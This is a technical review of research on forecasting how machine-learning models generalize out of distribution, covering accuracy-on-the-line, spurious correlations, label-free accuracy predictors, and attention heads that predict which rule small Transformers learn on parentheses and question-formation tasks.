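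Whether a person knows a rule they don't apply may not matter much for forecasting their answers. Someone who recognizes the right curve but types flat predictions will still be wrong. However, labeling that person an example learner could lead to a bad forecast if a new format makes the rule easier to use.

The label also doesn't necessarily reflect what people were trying to do. Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 people about their approach to the shape task, and 17 said they had looked for a rule without finding one. In a replication of the 2014 task, Roderick Seow found preliminary evidence that some learners switch abruptly from searching for a rule to applying one, so a person who stops practicing just before that switch could get a different label from one who stops just after it.

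General questionnaires do not solve this problem. McDaniel, Wally and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the labels and students' answers to two surveys about deep and surface approaches to studying. This fits LoGiudice's finding that such self-reports hardly predict transfer.

### Testing neural networks in the same way

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted this research to neural networks. In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner has to name a green circle after one of three kinds of training:

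| Condition | Training objects | Rule learner's answer | Example learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds, purple circles | Depends on whether it favors color or shape | Depends on whether it favors color or shape |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds, purple diamonds | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds, purple diamonds, purple circles | Dax | Undecided |

In the partial-exposure condition, diamonds can be either dax or fep, so a rule learner concludes that only color matters. An example learner compares the green circle with the examples it has seen. The circle shares its color with the green diamonds and its shape with the purple circles, so both names seem equally plausible to this learner.

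The researchers measure the tendency to rely on examples by subtracting accuracy after partial exposure from accuracy after zero-shot training, both tested on the combination missing from training. A score of 0 indicates a rule learner, and higher scores indicate more reliance on examples. They measure a separate bias, toward the feature that is easier to learn, by how far accuracy in the cue-conflict condition differs from 50%.

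Next they trained small text networks to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, using the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. All the test reviews contained "film". Networks that had never seen the word classified 84% of them correctly. Accuracy fell to 30.1% when "film" had appeared in half of the training reviews with the opposite sentiment to the test reviews and in none with the same sentiment. The score was therefore 0.54, which indicates strong reliance on examples. Some of the drop may be because "film" was easier to learn than sentiment.

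Image networks trained on photographs of faces gave clearer evidence of relying on examples, even when the two features were equally easy to learn. In one test, the networks had to recognize blond hair in men after training without any blond men. They got 68.2% right when the training data contained no men, but only 49.8% when it included men with other hair colors, even though hair color alone was still enough to classify every training image correctly.

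This is good evidence about how these kinds of networks tend to generalize, but it doesn't let us forecast what a particular trained model will do, because calculating the score requires comparing networks trained separately under different conditions and knowing the correct answers for the unfamiliar combination. Li and colleagues' later experiment with parentheses does forecast what individual models will do.

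## How far does accuracy predict behavior under a distribution shift?

Testing a model on held-out in-distribution (ID) data is easy, so reading a model's strategy is useful only if it helps predict something the test score doesn't. For many shifts in image data, the test score leaves very little unpredicted.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. For each shift, they compared models trained on the same data, plotting each model's accuracy on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set against its accuracy on an in-distribution (ID) one. On most of the shifts they studied, the points lay close to a straight line.

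One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. Other researchers had closely followed the original procedure to assemble a second test set, CIFAR-10.2. Models did worse on it, but by a predictable amount. Across 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in OOD accuracy. For satellite images taken several years after the training images, it accounted for 98.4% across 162 models. Making a network larger, training it longer or giving it more ID data only moved it along the line.

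The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues pass each accuracy through the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. They then fit

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*.

Suppose *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0. A new model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of about 82%. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the prediction is about 88%.

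Finding *a* and *b* this way requires labeled OOD data and other models to test on it. Without them, a developer who trusts that the line slopes upward can still rank models, because the one with the highest ID accuracy should also do best on the new data. The line does not predict individual answers.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why a line might appear. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, centered at *μ* and −*μ*, each with spread *σ*. A linear classifier with weights *θ* chooses a class by the sign of *θ*·*x*, and its ID accuracy is Φ(*θ*·*μ* / *σ*‖*θ*‖). The shift multiplies the centers by *α* and the spread by *γ*, and moves the centers a distance *β* in a random direction *Δ* (in opposite directions for the two classes). Substituting the new values gives

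Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (*α*/*γ*) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (*β*/*γσ*) · (*θ*·*Δ* / ‖*θ*‖).

The first term is a line with slope *α*/*γ*. The second depends on how closely the shift aligns with the direction the classifier relies on. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero and every classifier falls near the line.

This argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If an adversary who knows the models picks *Δ*, the relationship can break down. A test set designed to catch a particular heuristic is a milder case of this, so there is little reason to expect a clean linear relationship on such a test set.

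The share of variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that in-distribution accuracy explains depends partly on how much the models differ in accuracy. A line fitted to models with in-distribution accuracies from 50% to 95% can explain nearly all the variation and still be of little use for choosing between two models at 94.5% and 94.7%.

### Equal scores, different behavior

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and models must detect tumors in images from a hospital that is not in the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photos also weakened the relationship, and the line accounted for only 44% of the variation.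 When the noise had the same covariance as the photos, meaning that its pixels varied together in the same way, the line accounted for 93%.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with one copy of BERT, an early Transformer already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a specific task) 100 separate times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier added on top.

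The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On in-distribution data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs chosen to expose simple heuristics. One such heuristic is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

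HANS has six main categories, and the models were reasonably consistent on five of them. On the sixth, where word overlap suggests "yes" but the right answer is "no", accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best models had not mastered the grammar and were only following the heuristic less often. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work in which the better and worse models also fell into separate regions of weight space.

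D'Amour and colleagues looked for such underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained models with different random seeds or other arbitrary changes, then gave them **stress tests**, which check for specific behavior that ordinary ID tests can miss. Some stress tests compare results across subgroups, some use shifted data, and others edit inputs to see whether the answers change when they shouldn't. In every area, models with similar ID scores behaved differently on stress tests.

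### When higher accuracy predicts worse performance

Spurious correlations can make the line slope downward. These are associations between a feature and the right answer that hold in the training data but not elsewhere, like the link between sex and hair color in the collection of faces. If the new data reverse the association, the models that rely on it most tend to have the highest ID accuracy and the lowest OOD accuracy.

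In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that higher ID accuracy tended to go with lower OOD accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. The pattern held among the retrained versions of nearly every network. The ID differences were tiny, so Teney and colleagues also trained versions with a penalty that pushed the models to rely on different features. These versions covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern much clearer.

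The downward slope disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes of ordinary training. The points then formed a vertical band, as in an earlier study that had reported no downward slopes. Earlier researchers may therefore have missed such slopes because of the models they chose. In a later version of their paper, Teney and colleagues also report inverse correlations on four of five other datasets.

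Even a model's measured OOD accuracy may not carry over to a slightly stronger shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise at ten levels to images of handwritten digits and trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy ones. At level 4, the best networks from ordinary training averaged 97.4% accuracy, and those from a method called spectral decoupling averaged 97.8%. At level 6, they averaged 54.8% and 76.5%. The researchers separately compared two small networks that were both highly accurate on clean digits. Visualizations of what each network relied on suggested that one used local details, which noise easily destroys, and the other used the overall shape.

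### Does a clean line show that models are robust?

On many datasets, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern shows a problem with the benchmarks, not that spurious correlations are rarely a problem in practice. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had the pattern, which suggests that those datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

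Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of them show a chest tube, which a doctor inserts after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. But if a benchmark's out-of-distribution images come from another hospital where most of the patients also have tubes, the model will still do well on them.

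Benchmarks built to test for spurious correlations have problems too. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best training methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks are not meaningful measures. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. For large models trained on web data, it may be unclear which data are new. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the supposedly different domains in standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and suggests that such models may have seen some of the test data in training.

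Even when out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises steadily with in-distribution (ID) accuracy across a whole dataset, it can fall on many of the examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, recorded which OOD examples each of hundreds or thousands of models got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. On a collection of 71,433 chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For both to be true, accuracy on the other 23% of the images has to rise much more steeply with ID accuracy than it falls on the subset.

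A search through so many examples might find a downward slope by luck, so the researchers tested each subset on models they had not used to select it. The slope remained, though it was weaker when these models also had different architectures. Random subsets kept the upward slope. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the method was not just finding hard examples. The size of the largest subset with a clear downward slope varied by dataset. On PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was only 6% of the OOD data.

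It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images had a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61% in the full set. That difference is too small for a doctor to recognize in advance which patients a more accurate model would serve worse. The downward slopes also did not appear for models trained on both images and text. Their ID and OOD accuracies on the selected examples were positively correlated (0.62 to 1.00). Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this doesn't show these models are robust, since the ID and OOD sets might both be new to them, or both might have been in their training data.

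The overall line can still be useful, because a hospital whose patients resemble the full OOD set will make fewer mistakes in total if it chooses the model with the highest ID accuracy. The average is a poor guide when the mix of patients changes or when mistakes about one group are especially serious.

### Forecasts from the model's outputs

A developer who has new inputs but no labels for them can still estimate the model's accuracy from its outputs. A classifier typically gives each possible answer a probability, and its **confidence** is the probability of the answer it chooses. The simplest method uses average confidence as the estimate, so if confidence averages 85% on the new data, the developer predicts that 85% of the answers are right.

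Many models are overconfident, so their average confidence on new data overestimates their accuracy. **Difference of Confidences** (DoC) instead takes the drop in average confidence from in-distribution (ID) data to new data as the drop in accuracy. If a model has 90% ID accuracy and its average confidence falls from 95% on ID data to 85% on new data, its estimated accuracy on the new data is 80%.

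**Average Thresholded Confidence** (ATC) predicts accuracy on new data using a confidence cutoff fitted on in-distribution (ID) data. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 ID examples right, the developer finds the confidence level that 900 of those 1,000 examples exceed, say 0.7. If 640 of 1,000 new examples exceed 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 64%.

A third approach requires several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, also follows a line from ID to OOD data. Measuring agreement requires no labels. When accuracy follows a line too, the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept, so a developer can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

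Yu and colleagues compared ten predictors on the 29 datasets in *ODP-Bench*, using 1,444 models. They measured the rank correlation between each predictor's scores and the models' true accuracies. Many earlier evaluations had ranked only models with the same architecture, where correlations are often above 0.95. Yu and colleagues ranked different architectures together, as a developer choosing among available models would need to do. These are some of their results:

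| OOD data | DoC | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: photos with blur, noise and other corruptions | 0.884 | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-V2: a newly collected set of photos | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| iWildCam: wildlife photos from new camera locations | 0.341 | 0.669 | 0.508 |
| Camelyon17: tissue images from a new hospital | −0.506 | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.162 |
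| CheXpert: X-rays of women who are ill | −0.752 | 0.052 | −0.530 |

Yu and colleagues count a predictor as effective if its correlation is above 0.7. Agreement is effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and DoC on 5. Plain ID accuracy is not among the ten predictors, so these figures do not show how much the ten improve on it.

The worst results came from datasets with strong spurious correlations, such as CelebA, a collection of faces. Models often confidently label blond men as not blond, which misleads any predictor that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy. To check whether the poor results came simply from testing on a single group, Yu and colleagues tested five predictors separately on each category of PACS, which has no such spurious correlation. Average rank correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, so spurious correlations are the more likely cause of the poor results.

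The only predictor to score above 0.7 on CheXpert measures how well the model's internal features separate the classes. It scored 0.78 there but −0.85 on a dataset of online comments, so it is no more dependable in general.

### Different rules behind identical outputs

In the number task, the model that counts digits and the one that compares values disagree about 0.65 and 0.8. One of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Two models that both count digits would agree on the wrong answer, 0.65, perhaps with high confidence, and a predictor based on agreement or confidence would overestimate their accuracy.

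If all the available inputs are like the training pairs, the digit counter and the value comparer give the same answers, and their confidence could match as well. Any method that uses only these outputs must then forecast the same accuracy for both models. On decimals where one model scores 0% and the other 100%, that forecast will be at least 50 percentage points off for one of them.

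## Can attention patterns reveal which rule a model will apply to new inputs?

When two models give the same answer to every available input, evidence about how they will differ has to come from their internals or their training. Li and colleagues compared both kinds of evidence on a simple task, judging strings of parentheses. They trained hundreds of small Transformers that did almost perfectly on in-distribution (ID) strings. They then predicted which rule each model would follow on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings from where its attention heads put their weight on ID strings.

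### Counting and nesting

The model reads a string of opening and closing parentheses and answers "true" or "false". Let *o*(*j*) be the number of opening parentheses among the first *j* symbols, *c*(*j*) the number of closing ones, and *n* the length of the string. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Equal counts:** the answer is "true" if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- **Proper nesting:** the answer is "true" if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and also *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position *j* from 1 to *n*.

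The second rule is the usual one in arithmetic, where a closing parenthesis has to close one that is already open. The difference *o*(*j*) − *c*(*j*) is the running depth, which for a properly nested string is the number of parentheses still open. For the string "())(", it works out as follows:

| Position *j* | Symbol | *o*(*j*) | *c*(*j*) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
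| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The string has two opening and two closing parentheses, so the counting rule gives "true". The nesting rule gives "false" because the depth falls below zero at position 3, where the second closing parenthesis has no opening parenthesis to match. A position with negative depth is called a **violation**. Position 4 is not a violation because the depth is back at zero.

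Half of the training strings are properly nested, such as "(())", and are true under both the nesting rule and the counting rule. The other half have unequal counts, such as "()))", and are false under both. The OOD test set consists of 1,000 strings like "())(", which have equal counts but bad nesting. These are all false under the nesting rule, so Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share that a model calls false. A model that follows the counting rule scores 0%, and one that follows the nesting rule scores 100%. A model that calls every string false would also score 100% on the OOD test, but it would get half of the ID strings wrong.

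### What the 270 models learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) first described these models in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* and released their weights. The 270 Transformers differ in their random seeds and their **hyperparameters** (choices a developer makes before training). The researchers used one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of **weight decay**, a pressure during training that keeps the weights small. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models, using five sets of initial weights and three orders of the training data.

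Each model trained for five epochs on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols. All 270 models reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy, but their out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%.

To see whether the models fell into groups, Li and colleagues placed them on a map according to their output probabilities on the OOD strings, with similar models close together. One cluster followed the counting rule and another leaned toward nesting. A third, much smaller cluster judged OOD strings by their first symbol alone, although none of its models did this on ID data. Depth and weight decay had the most influence on where a model ended up:

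| Layers | Behavior on OOD strings | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| One | Counting or the first-symbol heuristic, never nesting | Every model counts |
| Two | Mostly toward nesting; 2% of models score below 20% | More nesting |
| Three | Very mixed, with counting the most common outcome | More counting |

If weight decay pushes a model toward the simplest rule, as people sometimes expect, which rule is simplest seems to depend on the number of layers. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference.

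Chance also affected OOD accuracy. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the training data often moved it by at least 10 percentage points, and by more than 90 in the most extreme case. Models that ended up using the nesting rule often did so long after reaching 99% ID accuracy, so a developer who watched only ID accuracy would not have noticed the change.

Li and colleagues see the clusters as evidence that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. This fits the counting rule better than the nesting rule. Of the 270 models, 66 scored exactly 0% on the OOD strings, but only 3 scored exactly 100% and only 28 reached 90%. When the researchers test whether they can predict nesting, they classify any model with an OOD accuracy above 50% as nesting, though such a model may still accept many badly nested strings.

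### Heads that track violations

Each model gives its answer at the end-of-string marker, so the researchers looked at how each head distributes its attention from this marker over the symbols before it.

A head tracks violations on a string if there is a cutoff such that every violation gets at least that much attention and every other position gets less, or the other way around. In "()))", the depths are 1, 0, −1 and −2, so positions 3 and 4 are violations. A head that gives the four symbols weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 tracks them, because a cutoff of 0.2 separates the violations from the other positions. A head with weights of 0.1, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.1 does not track them, because no cutoff separates them.

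Li and colleagues call a head **hierarchical** if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. In the ID data, these are all "false" strings, since a properly nested string has no violations. Almost all hierarchical heads belong to one of two types. A **violation-detecting** head always gives more attention to the violations. A **sign-matching** head favors violations if the last symbol is itself a violation, and otherwise favors the other positions. The difference shows up when a string goes below zero and comes back:

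| String | Final depth | Violation-detecting head favors | Sign-matching head favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "()))" | −2 | Positions 3 and 4 | Positions 3 and 4 |
| "))((((" | 2 | Positions 1 to 3 | Positions 4 to 6 |
| "())(" | 0 | Position 3 | Positions 1, 2 and 4 |

The first two strings could appear in the ID data. The third is OOD, and its entries assume that the head keeps working as it does on ID data, but some heads don't. Among models with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

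These heads are a reasonable clue that a model uses the nesting rule, because a model that only counts doesn't need them. Counting depends on the two totals at the end of the string, not on where the depth fell below zero. A head that separates violations from other positions shows that the model has computed something about the depth at each position.

No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer. This is expected, because the attention a symbol receives from the end marker in that layer can depend only on the symbol and its position. Whether position 3 is a violation also depends on positions 1 and 2, and that information reaches position 3 only after one layer of attention. One-layer models therefore have no hierarchical heads, which may be why none of them learned nesting.

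### Forecasting the rule

The simplest forecast is that a model will follow the nesting rule if it has at least one hierarchical head on in-distribution data. Across the 180 models with two or three layers, this forecast has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68, so its positive predictions are rarely wrong, but it misses about a third of the models that lean toward nesting.

The researchers also tried identifying the heads from their behavior on the OOD strings. This did slightly worse, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.53, so using only ID data did not hurt the results here.

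A model can follow the nesting rule without a hierarchical head, which helps explain the low recall. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Wen and colleagues that uniform attention, where a head attends equally to all available positions, is enough to check whether parentheses are balanced. In one possible version, each position in the first layer averages the symbols up to that point, counting an opening parenthesis as 1 and a closing one as −1. For "())(", the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The next part of the layer marks negative averages with a 1 and the rest with a 0, giving 0, 0, 1 and 0. In the second layer, the end marker averages these marks and gets 1/4. Any result above zero means the string has a violation somewhere. Every head in this model has the same uniform pattern, so a search for heads that single out violations would find none.

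The high precision may partly reflect model depth. Two-layer models mostly lean toward nesting, so predicting nesting for any of them is likely to be right whether or not it has a hierarchical head. The researchers therefore compared models with the same depth and weight decay. All two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned nesting, so that group could not show whether the head helps prediction. In each of the other groups with two or three layers, the median model without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of models with one. The heads therefore help predict which rule a model learned even when depth and weight decay are known.

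None of this requires the head itself to carry out the rule. When the researchers flattened the attention patterns, some models with sign-matching heads followed nesting more closely than before.

### Forecasts for models trained with new settings

Researchers who look through hundreds of models for a pattern that goes with a rule may find one that works only for those models. Li and colleagues therefore also tested forecasts on models they had held out. They compared three sources of information: the hyperparameters alone, the presence of a hierarchical head, and a broader set of statistics about attention on ID strings. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing would give 0.5:

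| Information used | Random split | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

In the random split, 150 of the 270 models were available for fitting the predictors, and the other 120 were for testing. Hyperparameters were easily the best predictor, and using them takes much less work because it doesn't require examining the model's internals. There were 18 combinations of hyperparameters, so a test model had the same combination as about eight models in the fitting set on average, and if all eight had learned to count, the test model probably had too.

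For the second test, the researchers held out whole settings, so the predictors had no examples of models trained in the same way. This is closer to the position of a developer with a new model, who rarely has copies trained with the same hyperparameters whose OOD behavior is already known. A developer who does have such copies can predict fairly well which rule the new model will apply without examining its internals.

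The score of 0.54 for hyperparameters somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Models trained with the same settings get the same or nearly the same forecast from their hyperparameters, so this predictor can barely rank them and is bound to score near 0.5. The more informative result is that the two attention-based predictors stayed well above 0.5.

They were also less accurate than on the random split, probably in part because some of their earlier success came from recognizing how many layers a model had. A one-layer model never has a hierarchical head and never learns nesting, so the head's absence correctly predicts its behavior, but so does its number of layers. Counting layers doesn't help distinguish between two models with the same number of layers.

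AUROC could be computed for only six of the unseen settings, because it requires at least one model of each kind. With so few settings, the gap of 0.02 between the simple head rule and the broader statistics is too small to matter. The large drop from 0.95 to 0.54 is still worth taking seriously, and so is the finding that a yes-or-no check for one type of head kept most of its predictive value.

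### The same test with English questions

For a second test, Li and colleagues used models that turn English statements into questions. The data and training procedure come from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). The models have to move an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

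Again, two rules fit the training data. The linear rule moves the sentence's first auxiliary to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. In the ID sentences, these are always the same word. They differ in OOD sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

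The researchers studied 79 Transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters (adjustable numbers), more than a hundred times as many as the largest parentheses model had. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so hyperparameters could not have helped tell them apart. All had perfect in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

This time, the head to look for attends to the main auxiliary just before the model starts writing the question. A head counts if it is in the first three layers and gives that word more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of the ID sentences. The researchers varied both cutoffs widely. At every setting, models with such a head had higher average OOD accuracy than models without one, though the difference was not always significant.

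As a forecast of the hierarchical rule, having this head gave a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Forecasts for held-out models based on their attention patterns reached an AUROC of 0.76. The precision is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 79 models, 59 had the head, which together with the precision and recall implies these counts:

| | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head present | 45 | 14 |
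| Head absent | 8 | 12 |

Of the 79 models, 53 followed the hierarchical rule, so predicting "hierarchical" for every model would be right 67% of the time. Basing the prediction on whether a model has the head raises this to 72%. The head does separate the models somewhat, since 76% of those with it followed the hierarchical rule, compared with 40% of those without it.

The clue is probably weaker here because, like the training data, it fits both rules. In every in-distribution sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary, as the linear rule requires, would also pass the test. The clue was better in the parentheses task because a model that only counts doesn't need to track violations.

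In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues used a different head for this task, one that attends from the final period to the first noun. With 24 heads in the first three layers and many words they could attend to, there are many patterns to choose from, and some will correlate with the hierarchical rule by chance. The held-out result is therefore the more trustworthy of the two.

Any such forecast also describes the model at only one point in training. Qin and colleagues found that in some training runs, OOD accuracy kept swinging while ID accuracy stayed constant. In the runs that became stable, OOD accuracy ended at 0% or 100%. If OOD accuracy is still swinging, a correct reading of the model may no longer hold a few thousand steps later.

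### Tracking shuffled objects

A separate group, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), found a similar link between attention and method in a third task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, they trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements and give the final order. The models learned one of two methods, and which one depended heavily on chance.

In the first method, the model combines neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so that eight rearrangements take three rounds. The second method starts with a shortcut that rules out half of the possible final orders. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even. The model adds these up along the series to compute whether the final order is odd or even. It then uses something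 like the first method to choose among the remaining orders.

Attention heads that track odd and even appeared only in models using the second method. These models also generally did worse on long series, apparently because they did not carry out the remaining step reliably. A developer who found such a head could reasonably infer that the model uses the second method and expect it to be less accurate on longer inputs. But the researchers used the heads alongside probes and activation patching to identify the method, and did not measure how well the heads alone would predict a new model's performance.

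### Larger models and unknown rules

The parentheses models have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and all of these tasks are artificial. The researchers also knew the competing rules before they looked at any heads. Someone who had never thought of nesting would have had no reason to calculate the depth at each position, and a hierarchical head's attention weights would have looked irregular to them. The experiments therefore show that attention can help decide between known candidate rules. They did not test whether attention can be used to discover an unknown rule, which is a harder problem.

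The search is even harder in everyday language because, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), natural-language tasks have no single correct attention pattern to look for. The paper also reports that larger models learn attention patterns faster and more reliably. If every copy of a large model learns the same pattern, its presence can't explain why the copies behave differently. Li and colleagues expect some random variation to remain in large models, but expect each attention head to matter less.

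*Failure by Interference* (2025) tested how several models trained on ordinary text and code handle four versions of a parenthesis-balancing task, and found both sound and faulty components in the same model. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it lists 12 attention heads that work across the examples of at least one version of the task, but 11 of them work for only one. Finding one sound head isn't enough to predict what such a model will answer, because the answer also depends on how strongly the faulty components push toward a wrong one.

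In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behavior, and they rate attention in general as failing on all three. The parentheses experiment is at least a partial counterexample. The prediction that a model with a hierarchical head will reject badly nested strings could have failed on the 1,000 test strings, but it held for most of the flagged models. The rating seems fairer for the common practice of looking at a picture of attention weights and telling a plausible story about it.

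Researchers can also use a model's internals to forecast its behavior by building a simplified copy and observing what it does. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tested this on Transformers and found that the copies generally matched the originals less well on out-of-distribution data. A copy sometimes failed where the original succeeded and sometimes outperformed it. The hierarchical-head forecast avoids this problem because it doesn't reproduce the model's calculations, but it assumes that the link between heads and rules will hold for the next model.

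Results from larger language models are less encouraging so far, although they concern other tools and narrower predictions. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

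*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on olympiad-level mathematics. Entrants get a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still succeed after a specified change to the problem, such as different numbers. In the organizers' first trials, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the probe may have done little better than chance.

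## Can a known mechanism show which answers will be wrong?

A model that compares decimals by counting digits makes predictable mistakes, because it gets every pair wrong in which the smaller number is longer. Language models are usually less regular. A model may use a sound procedure on almost every input and still get a few wrong. To predict those errors, Huang and colleagues first identify the mechanism behind a model's correct answers. For each new input, they then check whether the same mechanism produced the answer. If it did not, they predict that the answer is wrong.

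### Proposing a mechanism

One of their tasks asks whether a price falls within a range, as in "Does the following item cost between $3.00 and $7.00? Item: $8.50." The researcher starts by proposing a **high-level causal model**, a short list of named variables and how each depends on the others. This one has two:

- The **lower check** is true if the price is above the lower limit.
- The **upper check** is true if the price is below the upper limit.

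The answer is "yes" if both conditions are true. Huang and colleagues reused this mechanism, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) had found in Alpaca, an earlier language model.

The proposal describes the task correctly, but that doesn't show that a language model works this way. A model could get the same answers by comparing the price's distance from the middle of the range with half the range's width, without checking the price against either end.

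### Finding a variable in the activations

Researchers can test the proposal with an **interchange intervention**, a form of activation patching that copies the value of a single variable from the model's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base). In the example above, the base is $8.50, which passes the lower check but fails the upper one. If the source passes the upper check, copying the result of that check should change the model's answer for the base from "no" to "yes".

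It is hard to know what to copy, because a variable is rarely stored in a single activation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two internal activations are *h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂, and it outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8.

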